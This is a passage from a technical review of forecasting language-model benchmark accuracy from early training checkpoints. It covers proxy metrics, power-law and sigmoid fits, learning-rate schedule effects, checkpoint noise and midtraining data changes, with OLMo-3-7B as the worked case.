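2. Divide these checkpoints into an earlier half and a later half. This is the inner split.
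3. For each proxy, fit a, b and c to the earlier half and extend the curve over the later half.
4. Measure how far each extended curve misses, and keep the proxy with the smallest normalised error.
5. Fit a new curve for that proxy to the whole window.
6. Read off its value at the target step.

The error in step 4 is the normalised mean absolute error (NMAE), which is the average distance between predicted and measured values divided by the range that the proxy covers during training. The division is needed because the proxies have different units (a rank can be in the hundreds, while a share of tokens cannot exceed 1) and because a proxy that hardly changes is easy to predict. Suppose one proxy covers a range of 0.30 and its curve misses by 0.006 on average, while another covers 0.02 and misses by 0.002. The second has the smaller average error, but its NMAE is 0.10 and the first proxy's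 is 0.02, so the procedure keeps the first.

None of the six steps uses benchmark scores, which helps with hard benchmarks, where early checkpoints may have no useful scores. But the procedure selects proxies only for predictability, so it could choose one that rises smoothly even if it has little to do with solving the problems.

The inner split also tests a much shorter extrapolation than the final forecast. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced, the earlier half of a window ending at step 350,000 ends near step 175,000, so the selection stage predicts at most twofold ahead. To match the ratio of a forecast to step 1.3 million, the fit would have to stop at step 94,000, using about a quarter of the checkpoints. For a window ending at step 80,000 and a target of 1.4 million, it would have to stop before step 5,000, where there may be almost nothing to fit. So a forecaster who wants to look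 18-fold ahead has to choose a proxy by its success at short range. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the best proxy depends on the inner split fraction and the window size, and that they have not systematically studied how much these choices matter.

### Why early checkpoints barely fix the ceiling

Two curves can agree closely throughout a fitting window and still diverge later. An example is the pair with (a, b, c) = (0.80, 0.60, 0.30) and (0.715, 0.684, 0.50), where t is in thousands of steps.

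| Step | Ceiling 0.80 | Ceiling 0.715 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 20,000 | 0.556 | 0.562 |
| 40,000 | 0.602 | 0.607 |
| 80,000 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| 350,000 | 0.697 | 0.678 |
| 1,400,000 | 0.732 | 0.697 |

The curves differ by at most 0.007 between steps 10,000 and 80,000, but by 0.035 at step 1.4 million. If the measurements fluctuate by about 0.007 from one checkpoint to the next, a handful of early ones cannot reliably show which curve is right.

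The parameters can compensate for each other. Over a short stretch of training, a higher ceiling with a smaller exponent gives nearly the same rise as a lower ceiling with a larger exponent, because the proxy has further to go but approaches the ceiling more slowly. Only the curvature distinguishes the two cases, and it is slight over an eightfold range of steps.

A simpler example has three measurements, 0.50, 0.56 and 0.60, at successive doublings. The ceiling is 0.68 and the forecast for step 1.4 million is 0.665. If the middle value were 0.557, the ceiling would rise to 0.73 and the forecast to 0.69. If it were 0.55, only 0.01 below the original value, there would be no ceiling, because the two gains would be equal and a proxy that gains the same amount at every doubling grows without limit. More checkpoints average out some of this noise, but a longer window helps more. In the table,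 the two curves are already 0.018 apart at step 350,000.

The forecast is more reliable than the estimated ceiling, a. The two curves' ceilings differ by 0.085, but their forecasts for step 1.4 million differ by less than half as much because neither curve has reached its ceiling by then. A forecaster can reasonably use the curve to predict accuracy at a particular step without treating a as the model's eventual limit.

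The same problem arises when fitting scaling laws to loss. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the constant term is hard to estimate because other coefficients easily shift to offset it, so a wide range of parameter values fits almost equally well. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fitted a separate law for each optimizer and found that small changes in the data could cause large, offsetting changes in a coefficient and its exponent while the curve stayed similar. It concludes that comparing exponents between two such laws is not robust. Likewise, a larger c for one benchmark's proxy may not mean that the model learns that benchmark faster.

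Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the forecasts differ. On an artificial data set, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. When the curves were extended to 300 times the compute of the fitted data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of almost 75. They also examined four real collections of models and looked for every curve that fitted at least as well as the one from the usual procedure. Those curves' compute estimates differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the usual procedure left a fitting error between 2% and 180% above the minimum. These factors are less of a concern for forecasts that look only 3.7-fold or 18-fold ahead, rather than 300-fold. They are also ratios of compute, and where a curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in loss corresponds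 to a huge difference in compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole range of predictions from curves that fit almost equally well. Their method divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates the smallest fitting error any curve in each box could have. It discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit, splits the others, and repeats until it has firm bounds on the forecast. For a law with three parameters, finding each end of the range took less than a minute.

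A rougher version needs no special software. In the four-checkpoint example, suppose the forecaster accepts any curve with a typical error below 0.002. Then c can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and the forecast for step 1.4 million ranges from 0.76 down to 0.71. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting 0.732 alone, and it takes one extra column in the search. The forecaster still has to judge how large an error to accept, which should depend on how much the proxy fluctuates between neighbouring checkpoints.

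### Windows, discarded points and starting values

A forecaster must also decide where the fitting window begins and ends. Choshen and colleagues found that a model's loss can be predicted from its own earlier checkpoints, but that reliable estimates may need up to 30% of the full training run. For OLMo-3-7B, 30% of pretraining is about step 420,000. A window that ends at step 350,000 covers 25% of the run, which is close to this guideline, while one that ends at step 80,000 covers less than 6%. The guideline is for loss. A proxy metric could need less of the run, but this would have to be demonstrated.

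Including the earliest checkpoints can make predictions less accurate. Loss often spikes or behaves erratically at the start of training, and a power law fits this phase poorly. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, Choshen and colleagues found prediction errors above 15% when they used all the checkpoints, and between 4% and 10% when they dropped those from the first 10 billion tokens. Dropping fewer checkpoints gave noisier results, and dropping more made little difference. They also describe the uninformative phase as roughly the first 10% of checkpoints.

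For a run as long as OLMo-3-7B's, these two rules give very different cutoffs. Ten billion tokens is about 2,400 steps, a negligible part of even the shorter window. Ten per cent of the run is 140,000 steps, which would remove that window entirely. The token count seems the better guide, because the early instability presumably depends on how much the model has learned rather than on the planned length of the run. But no one has established when this model's proxies stabilize. The window's starting point matters especially for a power law, because the proxy changes fastest at the beginning. Least squares will fit the curve to a few steep early points even if that makes the later ones fit worse.

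Li and colleagues tested discarding the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each training run when fitting laws across models of many sizes. Including checkpoints from the middle of training sometimes made the fits more stable, but not reliably, and the benefit depended on their other choices. They found no cut-off that was best in general. The safest course for a forecaster is to repeat the fit with several starting points and check whether the forecast changes.

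The optimiser's starting values can also affect the result, and this effect is harder to notice. Li and colleagues fitted a five-parameter law to data reconstructed from the 2022 study by Hoffmann and others. When they started the search at the values Hoffmann's team had published, the optimiser returned almost the same law, apparently because it stayed near its starting point. When they started it from each of 4,500 points on a grid, they found a law that fitted better. They therefore recommend a dense search over starting values, unless there is a strong independent reason to prefer one of them.

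An optimiser can even leave some parameters unchanged. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that this happened in 183 of 900 fits of one older form of scaling law and 510 of 900 fits of another. In those fits, the optimiser adjusted the other parameters but left a pair of scale parameters at their randomly drawn starting values. Such a fit can still follow the data well, so a good match inside the window is no evidence that the optimiser has estimated every parameter.

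Researchers guard against this in several ways. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) starts the search from several random points and calculates confidence intervals from the curvature of the error around the best fit. *Skaling* combines L-BFGS with random jumps between solutions, and gets equally good fits with a very different algorithm. For the three-parameter curve of a proxy, scanning c and solving for a and b is simpler than either and needs no starting values. But none of these methods removes the ambiguity in the data. Even if the optimiser finds the best fit, a wide range of parameter values fits almost as well. Confidence intervals based on curvature at one point may also be too narrow, since Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the set of good parameter values can be long and curved.

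Readers often cannot tell from a paper how much care went into these choices. Of the 51 papers in Li's survey, 23 did not describe how the fit was optimised.

### Predicting the proxy 3.7-fold ahead

Patel and colleagues tested the procedure on pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They fitted the curves on checkpoints up to step 350,000 and predicted each proxy at step 1,300,000, 3.7 times as far into training. The test covered the six reasoning benchmarks from their ranking experiment, with expert solutions from MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B.

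| Benchmark | NMAE at step 1,300,000 |
|---|---|
| AIME | 0.007 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.035 |
| HMMT, USACO, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, on average | 0.034 |
| All six, on average | 0.030 |

With a single held-out checkpoint, the NMAE is the absolute forecast error divided by the proxy's range. If a proxy rises from 0.40 to 0.70 during training, an NMAE of 0.03 means the forecast is off by 0.009, for example 0.691 when the true value is 0.70. With the same range, the AIME forecast would be off by 0.002 and the SuperGPQA forecast by about 0.01.

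These errors are small, but dividing by the proxy's range makes them look smaller, because the proxy makes most of its progress early, inside the fitting window. On the curve with a ceiling of 0.80, the proxy gains 0.231 between steps 10,000 and 1.3 million, and only 0.034 of that comes after step 350,000. A forecast of no further change would have an NMAE of 0.15 on that curve and 0.09 on the curve with a ceiling of 0.715. If the real proxies behave like these two curves, an NMAE of 0.03 is between a fifth and a third of the error of a no-change forecast. That is a real success, though a less dramatic one than "within 3%" suggests. Patel and colleagues do not compare their forecasts with a no-change baseline, which would have shown how much better the forecasts are. Choshen and colleagues used a similar baseline for loss, assuming that the target model would do no better than the best model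 already trained, and its average error was 18%.

The AIME result is probably partly luck. Inside the fitting window, its curve had an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.97 for SuperGPQA, so the AIME measurements were more scattered. For a curve of this shape, an R² of 0.93 corresponds to a typical scatter of 6 or 7% of the proxy's range. The held-out checkpoint should fluctuate about as much as the others, so even the correct curve would usually miss it by more than the 0.7% seen here. The average over six benchmarks is more trustworthy than any one of them, but the six results are not independent. They all come from the same training run and final checkpoint, so anything unusual about that checkpoint, including the effect of a falling learning rate, could shift them all together.

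The test is fair despite the selection among 80 proxies, because the checkpoint at step 1.3 million played no part in the choice. The error of 0.03 is therefore a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure worked on this run. But it is no evidence that proxy metrics in general follow power laws, because the inner split searches 80 series for one that a power law extrapolates well, and there is a good chance of finding one among so many. Patel writes, with suitable modesty, that good proxies with clean power laws can be found. The average error of all 80 proxies, or of a single proxy fixed in advance for all six benchmarks, would show how much of the regularity comes from the proxies and how much from the search.

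The curves also predict only the proxy. Patel and colleagues did not forecast accuracy on any of these six benchmarks from the pretraining run. They checked that the selected proxies rise with accuracy using checkpoints from post-training, when the model can already solve some of the problems. A developer who learned at step 350,000 that top-1 agreement with expert solutions to AIME problems would reach 0.70 would still not know whether the finished model could solve any of those problems.

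## How learning rate, noise and data changes alter the curve

The power law f(t) = a − b t^(−c) depends only on the number of steps. In a real run, the learning rate also falls, which lowers the loss by an amount that is hard to estimate from early checkpoints. Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints, and many developers switch to different data near the end of training.

### Why a mid-run checkpoint differs from a finished short run

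A high learning rate moves the weights a long way at each step. This speeds up early training, but later it makes the weights overshoot instead of settling. Developers therefore lower the learning rate after a warm-up, the first few thousand steps in which it rises from zero to its peak. The most common schedule lowers it along half a cosine wave, usually to a tenth of the peak, with the fastest drop in the middle.

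A run of 80,000 steps with such a schedule ends at a low learning rate. A checkpoint from step 80,000 of a much longer run has processed the same number of tokens, but its learning rate is still close to the peak, so its loss is higher. The law of Hoffmann and others describes finished runs, so applying it to the middle of a run introduces a bias, as Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*.

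One of their experiments shows roughly how large the effect is. They trained a model for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, then cut the rate to 9 × 10⁻⁵. A lower rate also slows progress, so they compared this run with one that stayed at the higher rate, matching the two by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. On that measure, 3,000 steps at the lower rate equal 900 at the higher one. At matched points, the run with the cut had the lower loss, and the gap grew from zero to about 0.09 before levelling off. A loss lower by 0.09 means the model typically gives the actual next token about 9% more probability.

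### The Multi-Power Law

In 2024 Tissue and others proposed a law for loss that takes the schedule into account. It treats the effect of a cut in the learning rate as a kind of momentum, so after a sudden cut the benefit still to come shrinks exponentially. Luo's team, working at about the same time, found that the benefit kept growing slowly for longer than an exponential allows, and they used a power law instead. Their Multi-Power Law is

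L(t) = L₀ + A · (S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − LD(t),

where

LD(t) = B · Σ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) · G(ηₖ^(−γ) · Sₖ(t)) and G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β).

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, with steps counted from the end of the warm-up, and the sum runs over all steps k up to t. The seven parameters to fit are L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ.

The first two terms are an ordinary power law in which the sum of the learning rates replaces the number of steps. S_W is the sum over the warm-up, and S₁(t) is the sum since then. Together, the first two terms approach the floor L₀.

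LD(t) is the further reduction in loss that comes from lowering the learning rate. Each cut contributes in proportion to its size, ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ, and B converts that size into a loss. The function G delays the benefit, starting close to 0 just after a cut and rising towards 1 as Sₖ(t), the sum of the learning rates since the cut, grows. C and γ determine how far G has risen for a given Sₖ(t), and it rises further when the new learning rate is lower. The exponent β determines how long the last part of the benefit takes. With β at 0.4, the value that Luo's team used in their preliminary experiments, 60% of the benefit has arrived when Cx is 9, and 84% when it is 99.

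If the learning rate is constant, LD(t) is zero because there are no cuts, and the sum of the learning rates is proportional to the number of steps. The formula then reduces to a plain power law in steps, so a forecaster who fits one implicitly assumes that the learning rate never changes.

Luo and colleagues also proved that a very similar law holds for a simpler problem, in which noisy gradient steps minimise a quadratic function whose curvature and noise follow certain power laws. This makes the law's form plausible for language models, though their loss is not quadratic.

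### How well it predicts unseen schedules

Luo's team tested the law on models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. For each size, they fitted it to the loss curves of three runs: 24,000 steps at a constant learning rate, 24,000 steps with a cosine schedule, and 16,000 steps with a single cut to 30% of the peak rate. They then predicted the full loss curves of runs with other schedules, including constant and cosine runs of 72,000 steps, runs that held the rate constant until near the end and then lowered it, and runs with a single cut to 10% or 60% of the peak.

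| Parameters | Mean error of the Multi-Power Law | Mean error of the law of Tissue and others |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0039 | 0.0047 |
| 100 million | 0.0038 | 0.0068 |
| 400 million | 0.0053 | 0.0071 |

These errors are small next to the reduction of 0.09 in the experiment with one cut. They are also not far above the random variation between runs, since repeating a run with a new random seed changed the loss by about 0.001. In a longer test, the team predicted the final loss of a 128,000-step cosine run from two runs of 24,000 steps. A plain power law fitted to the final losses of six cosine runs had more than three times the error, and those six runs took about five times as much compute.

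The evidence is weaker for large models. The largest model the team trained for these tests had 1 billion parameters. They also fitted the law to the loss curve of an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they used the whole curve, so the close match shows only that the formula can fit a curve of that shape. Predictions drifted slightly on long runs and at high peak learning rates.

All these tests are about loss. A forecaster could flip the formula to fit a proxy metric that rises towards a ceiling, but would have to check that the proxy responds to the learning rate in the same way. Benchmark scores do seem to respond to the learning rate schedule. Luo's team used their law to search for a schedule with a lower final loss, and the resulting model beat one trained with a cosine schedule on five of six benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. Differences of half a point could be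 noise, but the overall improvement is consistent with the lower loss.

### Where the OLMo-3-7B checkpoints fall

Ettinger and colleagues raised the learning rate of OLMo-3-7B to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps, then lowered it on a cosine schedule designed for 5 trillion tokens. They stretched the second half of the schedule so that the learning rate reached a tenth of its peak at 5.93 trillion tokens, when the schedule ended.

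The learning rates in the table follow from this description, assuming each batch is 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The last column gives the number of steps at the peak rate that would give the same sum of learning rates.

| Step | Tokens processed | Share of pretraining | Learning rate, as a share of the peak | Equivalent steps at the peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.34 trillion | 6% | 99% | 79,000 |
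| 350,000 | 1.47 trillion | 25% | 82% | 328,000 |
| 1,300,000 | 5.45 trillion | 92% | 11% | 702,000 |
| 1,400,000 | 5.87 trillion | 99% | 10% | 712,000 |

The learning rate completes only 1% of its eventual fall before step 80,000 and 20% before step 350,000. Both fitting windows therefore contain only checkpoints with a high learning rate, while both held-out checkpoints have a low one. The early checkpoints contain almost no information about how much the model gains when the rate falls.

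A plain power law in steps makes two errors here, in opposite directions. It overstates how much training remains, because the lower learning rate makes later updates smaller. Measured by the sum of the learning rates, one horizon shrinks from 18-fold to ninefold and the other from 3.7-fold to 2.1-fold. The power law also leaves out the benefit of lowering the learning rate.

The earlier example curve with a ceiling of 0.80 reaches 0.716 at 712,000 steps and 0.732 at 1.4 million, so the smaller updates would lower the proxy by about 0.016. If the falling learning rate raised it by about as much, the two errors would cancel, and the plain power law would look more accurate than its assumptions justify. That may partly explain why it worked so well over the 3.7-fold horizon. Patel and colleagues fitted curves in steps alone, so their results can't show whether this happened.

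Any such cancellation depends on the schedule. Some developers hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it quickly at the end. A power law fitted to the constant phase would correctly predict the pace of improvement in that phase but miss all the improvement from the final one. Good results on a cosine run are therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on such a run.

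### What a switch to new data does

After pretraining ended at step 1.4 million, the 7-billion-parameter model went through two more stages. In midtraining, it processed 100 billion tokens of a different mixture. It then processed another 50 billion tokens that included many long documents, which extended its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The base model that the institute released may therefore score quite differently from even a successful forecast for step 1.4 million.

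Web pages and academic PDFs made up about 90% of the pretraining data but only about a third of the midtraining mixture. Code made up roughly 20% of that mixture, mathematics 19%, questions with answers 14%, worked reasoning 8% and instructions with responses 6%. Ettinger and colleagues kept such task data out of pretraining, partly because it has an outsized effect on benchmark results.

They also ran midtraining with two mixtures of the same size, one without mathematics, code or worked reasoning, and the other without question-answering or instruction data.

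| Benchmark group | Without mathematics, code and reasoning | Without question-answering and instructions | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, other | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Written answers to questions | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |

A developer could start either lopsided run from the same pretrained model. A forecast based only on pretraining checkpoints would be the same for both runs, but their final mathematics scores would differ by more than 30 points. Better curve fitting cannot remove this error, because the developer chooses between the runs after the fitting window. Scores on the multiple-choice groups would differ by only 4 to 9 points, which is still too much for a forecaster to ignore.

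Some of the change in accuracy during midtraining comes from the learning rate instead of the data, because these were annealing runs, which lower the learning rate. Ettinger's team separated the two effects with short runs they call microanneals. A run of 5 billion tokens on web text alone scored 18.4 on GSM8K and 55.2 on MMLU, while a run of the same length that included synthetic reasoning data scored 26.8 and 53.7. The learning rate schedule was presumably the same in both runs, so the change in data raised GSM8K by 8.4 points and lowered MMLU by 1.5.

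New data could also change the relation between a proxy and accuracy. The midtraining mixture contains reasoning traces from strong models, and the expert solutions used to compute the proxies are similar texts. A model that learned the style of these traces would match more of the expert tokens, even if it solved no more problems. The proxy would then rise more than accuracy, and a curve fitted to proxy and accuracy before the data changed would forecast too high a score.

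Accuracy can also jump because of contamination, when the new data contain the benchmark's own questions. Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining sources and found complete validation or test sets of some benchmarks. After they removed the matches, scores on several benchmarks were noticeably lower than in a comparison run that kept them.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Even with a steady schedule and unchanged data, scores go up and down between checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (David Heineman and others) defines noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their mean. It defines signal as the largest difference between the scores of any two models in a group trained with similar compute, divided by the group's mean. Suppose the last checkpoints of a run average 60% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and comparable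 models range from 54% to 66% with a mean of 60%. The noise is then 1%, the signal is 20%, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

Heineman's team trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different random starting weights and ten with their data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between the repeated runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer can therefore use a single run to estimate which benchmarks are noisy. On ARC Challenge, scores spanned 1.7 percentage points within the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models.

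Noise affects both the scores used to fit the curve and the score of the held-out checkpoint. When Heineman's team predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores from those of smaller models, the errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the larger model's scores were noisier (a correlation of 0.65 across 30 tasks). They measured this noise at the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Early checkpoints are probably noisier, because a higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step.

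Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints often improves predictions. Heineman's team made the same kind of prediction using a probability-based version of each benchmark, but replaced each small model's final score with the average over its last few checkpoints. The error fell on 20 of 30 tasks, including GSM8K (from 7.5% to 3.9%) and BoolQ (from 4.1% to 2.5%), but it rose on HumanEval from 7.7% to 8.9%. The team also ranked partly trained models to predict their final order, a test closer to forecasting within a single training run. A moving average of each model's scores gave a better ranking than a single checkpoint at almost every step.

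A large test set does not always prevent noisy scores. On BoolQ, models swing between favouring the more common answer and the rarer one. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the benchmark after examining the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model, together with ten models from other developers. Suppose 60% of the correct answers are "yes". A checkpoint that gets 90% of the "yes" questions and 60% of the "no" questions right scores 78%. If the next checkpoint favours "no" and gets 60% and 90% right, it scores 72%, even though the model may have learned or forgotten nothing in between.

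More questions would reduce the sampling error but not this swing, because the tendency affects all the questions together. In Patel and colleagues' 18-fold test, the forecast of BoolQ accuracy from a proxy missed by 3.7 points and the forecast from compute missed by 3.4. That difference means very little on a benchmark with this kind of swing.

### What a forecaster can do

Averaging scores across checkpoints is the easiest precaution against noise. If the noise at each checkpoint is independent, averaging four checkpoints halves it. The checkpoints should be close together because the curve rises between them. On the example curve with a ceiling of 0.80, the proxy gains about 0.03 in 3,000 steps around step 10,000, but less than 0.002 around step 80,000. It also makes sense to average several checkpoints at the target, so that the test of a forecast doesn't depend on one unusually high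 or low score.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints, unlike averaging their scores, might partly offset the effect of a high learning rate. To monitor their 32-billion-parameter model during training, Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart and tested the resulting model. This probably cancels some of the back-and-forth movement that a high learning rate causes, and so imitates part of the effect of lowering it without further training.

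Replacing the step count with the sum of the learning rates would correct for smaller updates but still leave out the benefit of lowering the rate. If the errors from ignoring these two effects had been cancelling, correcting only one would make the forecast worse. To include the benefit, a forecaster also needs values for B, C, β and γ, which cannot be estimated from a window with an almost constant learning rate. They would have to come from other runs, and there is little evidence on how well they carry over to a larger model or to a proxy metric.

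Branching avoids most of these assumptions. The forecaster copies an early checkpoint, trains the copy for a short time while lowering the learning rate to its planned final value, and then measures the proxy. The main run continues unchanged. Each branch resembles a finished short run, so a power law can be fitted to points measured at the same learning rate. Branches from steps 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, each a tenth as long as the training before it, would add 15,000 steps, or about 1% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining.

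The length of the branches matters because the benefit of a lower learning rate takes time to appear. For 400-million-parameter runs of 24,000 steps, Luo's team found that the best length for the final decay was about 6,000 steps, a quarter of the run. Branches of a tenth would probably capture only part of the benefit. Making each branch the same share of the training before it should at least keep the shortfall similar across points. Ettinger and colleagues consider regular branches feasible for a 7-billion-parameter model but prohibitively expensive for one with 32 billion.

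A branch can also include the planned change of data, whose effect a curve fitted to pretraining cannot predict. Ettinger's team developed their midtraining mixtures this way, using earlier checkpoints while pretraining continued. In one such trial, a model trained on the final mixture scored 57.1 on mathematics, 27.7 on code and 76.1 on the non-science multiple-choice group. The released 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.7, 30.7 and 78.2. The trial was therefore within about 3 points on each group, although the comparison is loose because the released model also went through the long-context stage. By contrast, the choice of midtraining data changed the mathematics score by more than 30 points.

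## Predicting accuracy 18-fold ahead from the proxy, from loss and from compute

A developer can use a forecast of a proxy only after converting it into an accuracy. Patel and colleagues compared predicting accuracy from the proxy with two established methods, which predict it from the model's loss on ordinary web text and from training compute. They fitted each curve to OLMo-3-7B checkpoints up to step 80,000 and used it to predict accuracy at the end of pretraining, about 18 times as far into the run. Over ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points with the proxy, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with compute. The proxy was clearly more accurate on this run, but the methods differ in formula as well as predictor, and the comparison omits what is probably the strongest alternative.

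### The three curves

The proxy curve is a power law. Written like the curve for training time, with the proxy value Φ in place of the step, it is

accuracy = a − bΦ^(−c).

A proxy covers a narrow range, which makes this extrapolation shorter than "18-fold" suggests. On the earlier example curve with a ceiling of 0.80, the proxy rises from 0.50 at step 10,000 to 0.64 at step 80,000 and 0.73 at step 1.4 million. Forecasting from the proxy extends the curve by 0.09 beyond a window 0.14 wide. On a base-10 logarithmic scale of steps, the same forecast extends 1.24 units beyond a window 0.90 wide. This comparison leaves aside whether the final proxy value is measured or itself forecast.

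The loss curve comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, who proposed

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL),

where L is the loss on a validation text, Err is the share of questions the model gets wrong, and ε, k and γ are fitted. Patel's team used the loss on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

With k and γ positive, equal falls in loss multiply the part of accuracy above the floor 1 − ε by the same factor. Suppose the floor is 25% and accuracy rises from 55% to 60% as the loss falls from 2.6 to 2.5. The part above the floor then grows by a sixth, from 30 to 35 points. Three more falls of 0.1 would bring accuracy to 65.8%, 72.6% and 80.6%, so the gains keep getting larger. If accuracy starts to level off after the fitting window, the curve will predict too high a score. With the proxy's power law, the gains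 get smaller as Φ grows, because the subtracted term shrinks.

Gadre and colleagues designed their formula to predict the average error over 17 tasks, but Patel's team applied it to single tasks, where Gadre's team had already found it unreliable. Gadre's team trained 104 models on three datasets and fitted the curve across separate models trained on the same data. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of the models used in the fit, their forecast of the average error was off by between 0.05% and 2.94% of its true value, depending on the dataset. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse, with relative errors from 26% to 82% on HellaSwag. If the true error rate is 40%, a forecast that is off by 26% of that value is wrong by about 10 percentage points.

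The third curve uses only the number of steps. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, call this kind of forecast "one-step", because it goes directly from an input such as compute to a benchmark score. Following a 2024 study by Owen, Patel's team fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the logarithm of the step number. A common way to write it is

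accuracy = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−s(log₁₀ t − m))),

where l is the floor, u the ceiling, s the steepness and m the midpoint.

The ceiling of a sigmoid, like that of a power law, is hard to estimate from early checkpoints. Suppose a benchmark with a chance level of 25% scores 50% at step 10,000 and 65% at step 80,000. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% and another with a ceiling of 80% can both fit these scores exactly. Between those steps the two curves differ by less than 0.7 percentage points, but at step 1.4 million the first predicts 83.6% and the second 76.1%.

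*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a simple power law in compute describes the logarithm of accuracy well. If the negative logarithm of accuracy falls towards zero as a power of the step, the same two invented scores give a forecast of 79.9%, between those of the two sigmoids. But the paper's finding applies to a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, and this ratio rises during a run, from about 48 at step 80,000 to about 850 at the end for OLMo-3-7B.

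### The test on OLMo-3-7B

For each of the ten OLMES benchmarks, Patel's team fitted the three curves to the checkpoints up to step 80,000, chose a proxy using the inner split, and compared each prediction with the accuracy at the final checkpoint. They report the root mean squared error (RMSE), which here equals the absolute error because only one checkpoint is held out. An RMSE of 0.024 means that the forecast was 2.4 percentage points too high or too low.

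The table gives the error on each benchmark, with the smallest in bold.

| Benchmark | Chosen proxy | Weighting | Proxy | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | top-5 accuracy | uniform | **0.003** | 0.094 | 0.105 |
| BoolQ | top-5 accuracy | entropy | 0.037 | 0.111 | **0.034** |
| SocialIQA | top-3 accuracy | inverse frequency | 0.016 | **0.011** | 0.025 |
| WinoGrande | top-2 accuracy | inverse frequency | **0.010** | 0.078 | 0.018 |
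| ARC Challenge | top-3 accuracy | expert-disagreement | **0.022** | 0.131 | 0.071 |
| ARC Easy | top-3 accuracy | probability | 0.049 | **0.001** | 0.036 |
| CommonsenseQA | top-1 accuracy | inverse frequency | **0.004** | 0.023 | 0.129 |
| MMLU | top-2 accuracy | frequency | **0.001** | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| OpenBookQA | top-1 accuracy | entropy | 0.069 | 0.086 | **0.000** |
| PIQA | reciprocal rank | probability | 0.029 | **0.025** | 0.068 |
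| Mean | | | **0.024** | 0.059 | 0.055 |

The proxy had the smallest error on five benchmarks, loss on three and compute on two. Its main strength is that it rarely has large errors. Its forecasts were within 5 points on nine benchmarks, compared with five each for loss and compute. Its largest error was 6.9 points, against 13.1 for loss and 12.9 for compute. This matters because a developer cannot know in advance which forecasts will be bad.

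A different benchmark shows how much a score can change after step 80,000. *How2Everything* (2026) scored the same model on how-to procedures at eight points in pretraining. The score was 4.1 at step 14,000, 12.4 at step 71,000 and 21.6 at the last checkpoint, step 1,413,814. More than half of the rise came after the first two measurements. A straight line through those two, drawn against the logarithm of the step, would have predicted 27.7 for the last checkpoint. The later rise was also too uneven for a smooth curve to follow, whatever its horizontal axis. The score stayed at about 17.8 from step 283,000 to step 566,000, then reached 22.0 by step 848,000 and barely changed after that.

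### HellaSwag, where two good fits overshoot

On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well, each with an R² above 0.9. At the final checkpoint, the loss curve overestimated accuracy by 9.4 percentage points and the sigmoid curve by 10.5, while the proxy curve was off by 0.3.

As with the proxy's own curve over time, a good fit inside the window didn't help in choosing between the formulas. Both overshoots are expected from the formulas' shapes. The exponential rises faster as loss falls, and the sigmoid can level off in the right place only if the window contains enough of the bend to show where the ceiling is.

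On WinoGrande, the loss curve again predicted too high a score, by 7.8 points, but the sigmoid's forecast was slightly too low. Because the sigmoid does not always err in the same direction, a developer could not correct the compute forecasts by lowering them all by a fixed amount.

### ARC Easy and OpenBookQA, where the proxy loses

Patel and colleagues write that on tasks where a baseline wins, "the proxy-based fit is comparable". That is fair for BoolQ, SocialIQA and PIQA, where the proxy's error is at most half a point larger than the baseline's, but not for ARC Easy or OpenBookQA. On ARC Easy, the proxy forecast was off by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1, and even the compute forecast was more accurate than the proxy's. On OpenBookQA, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points and the compute forecast by at most 0.05.

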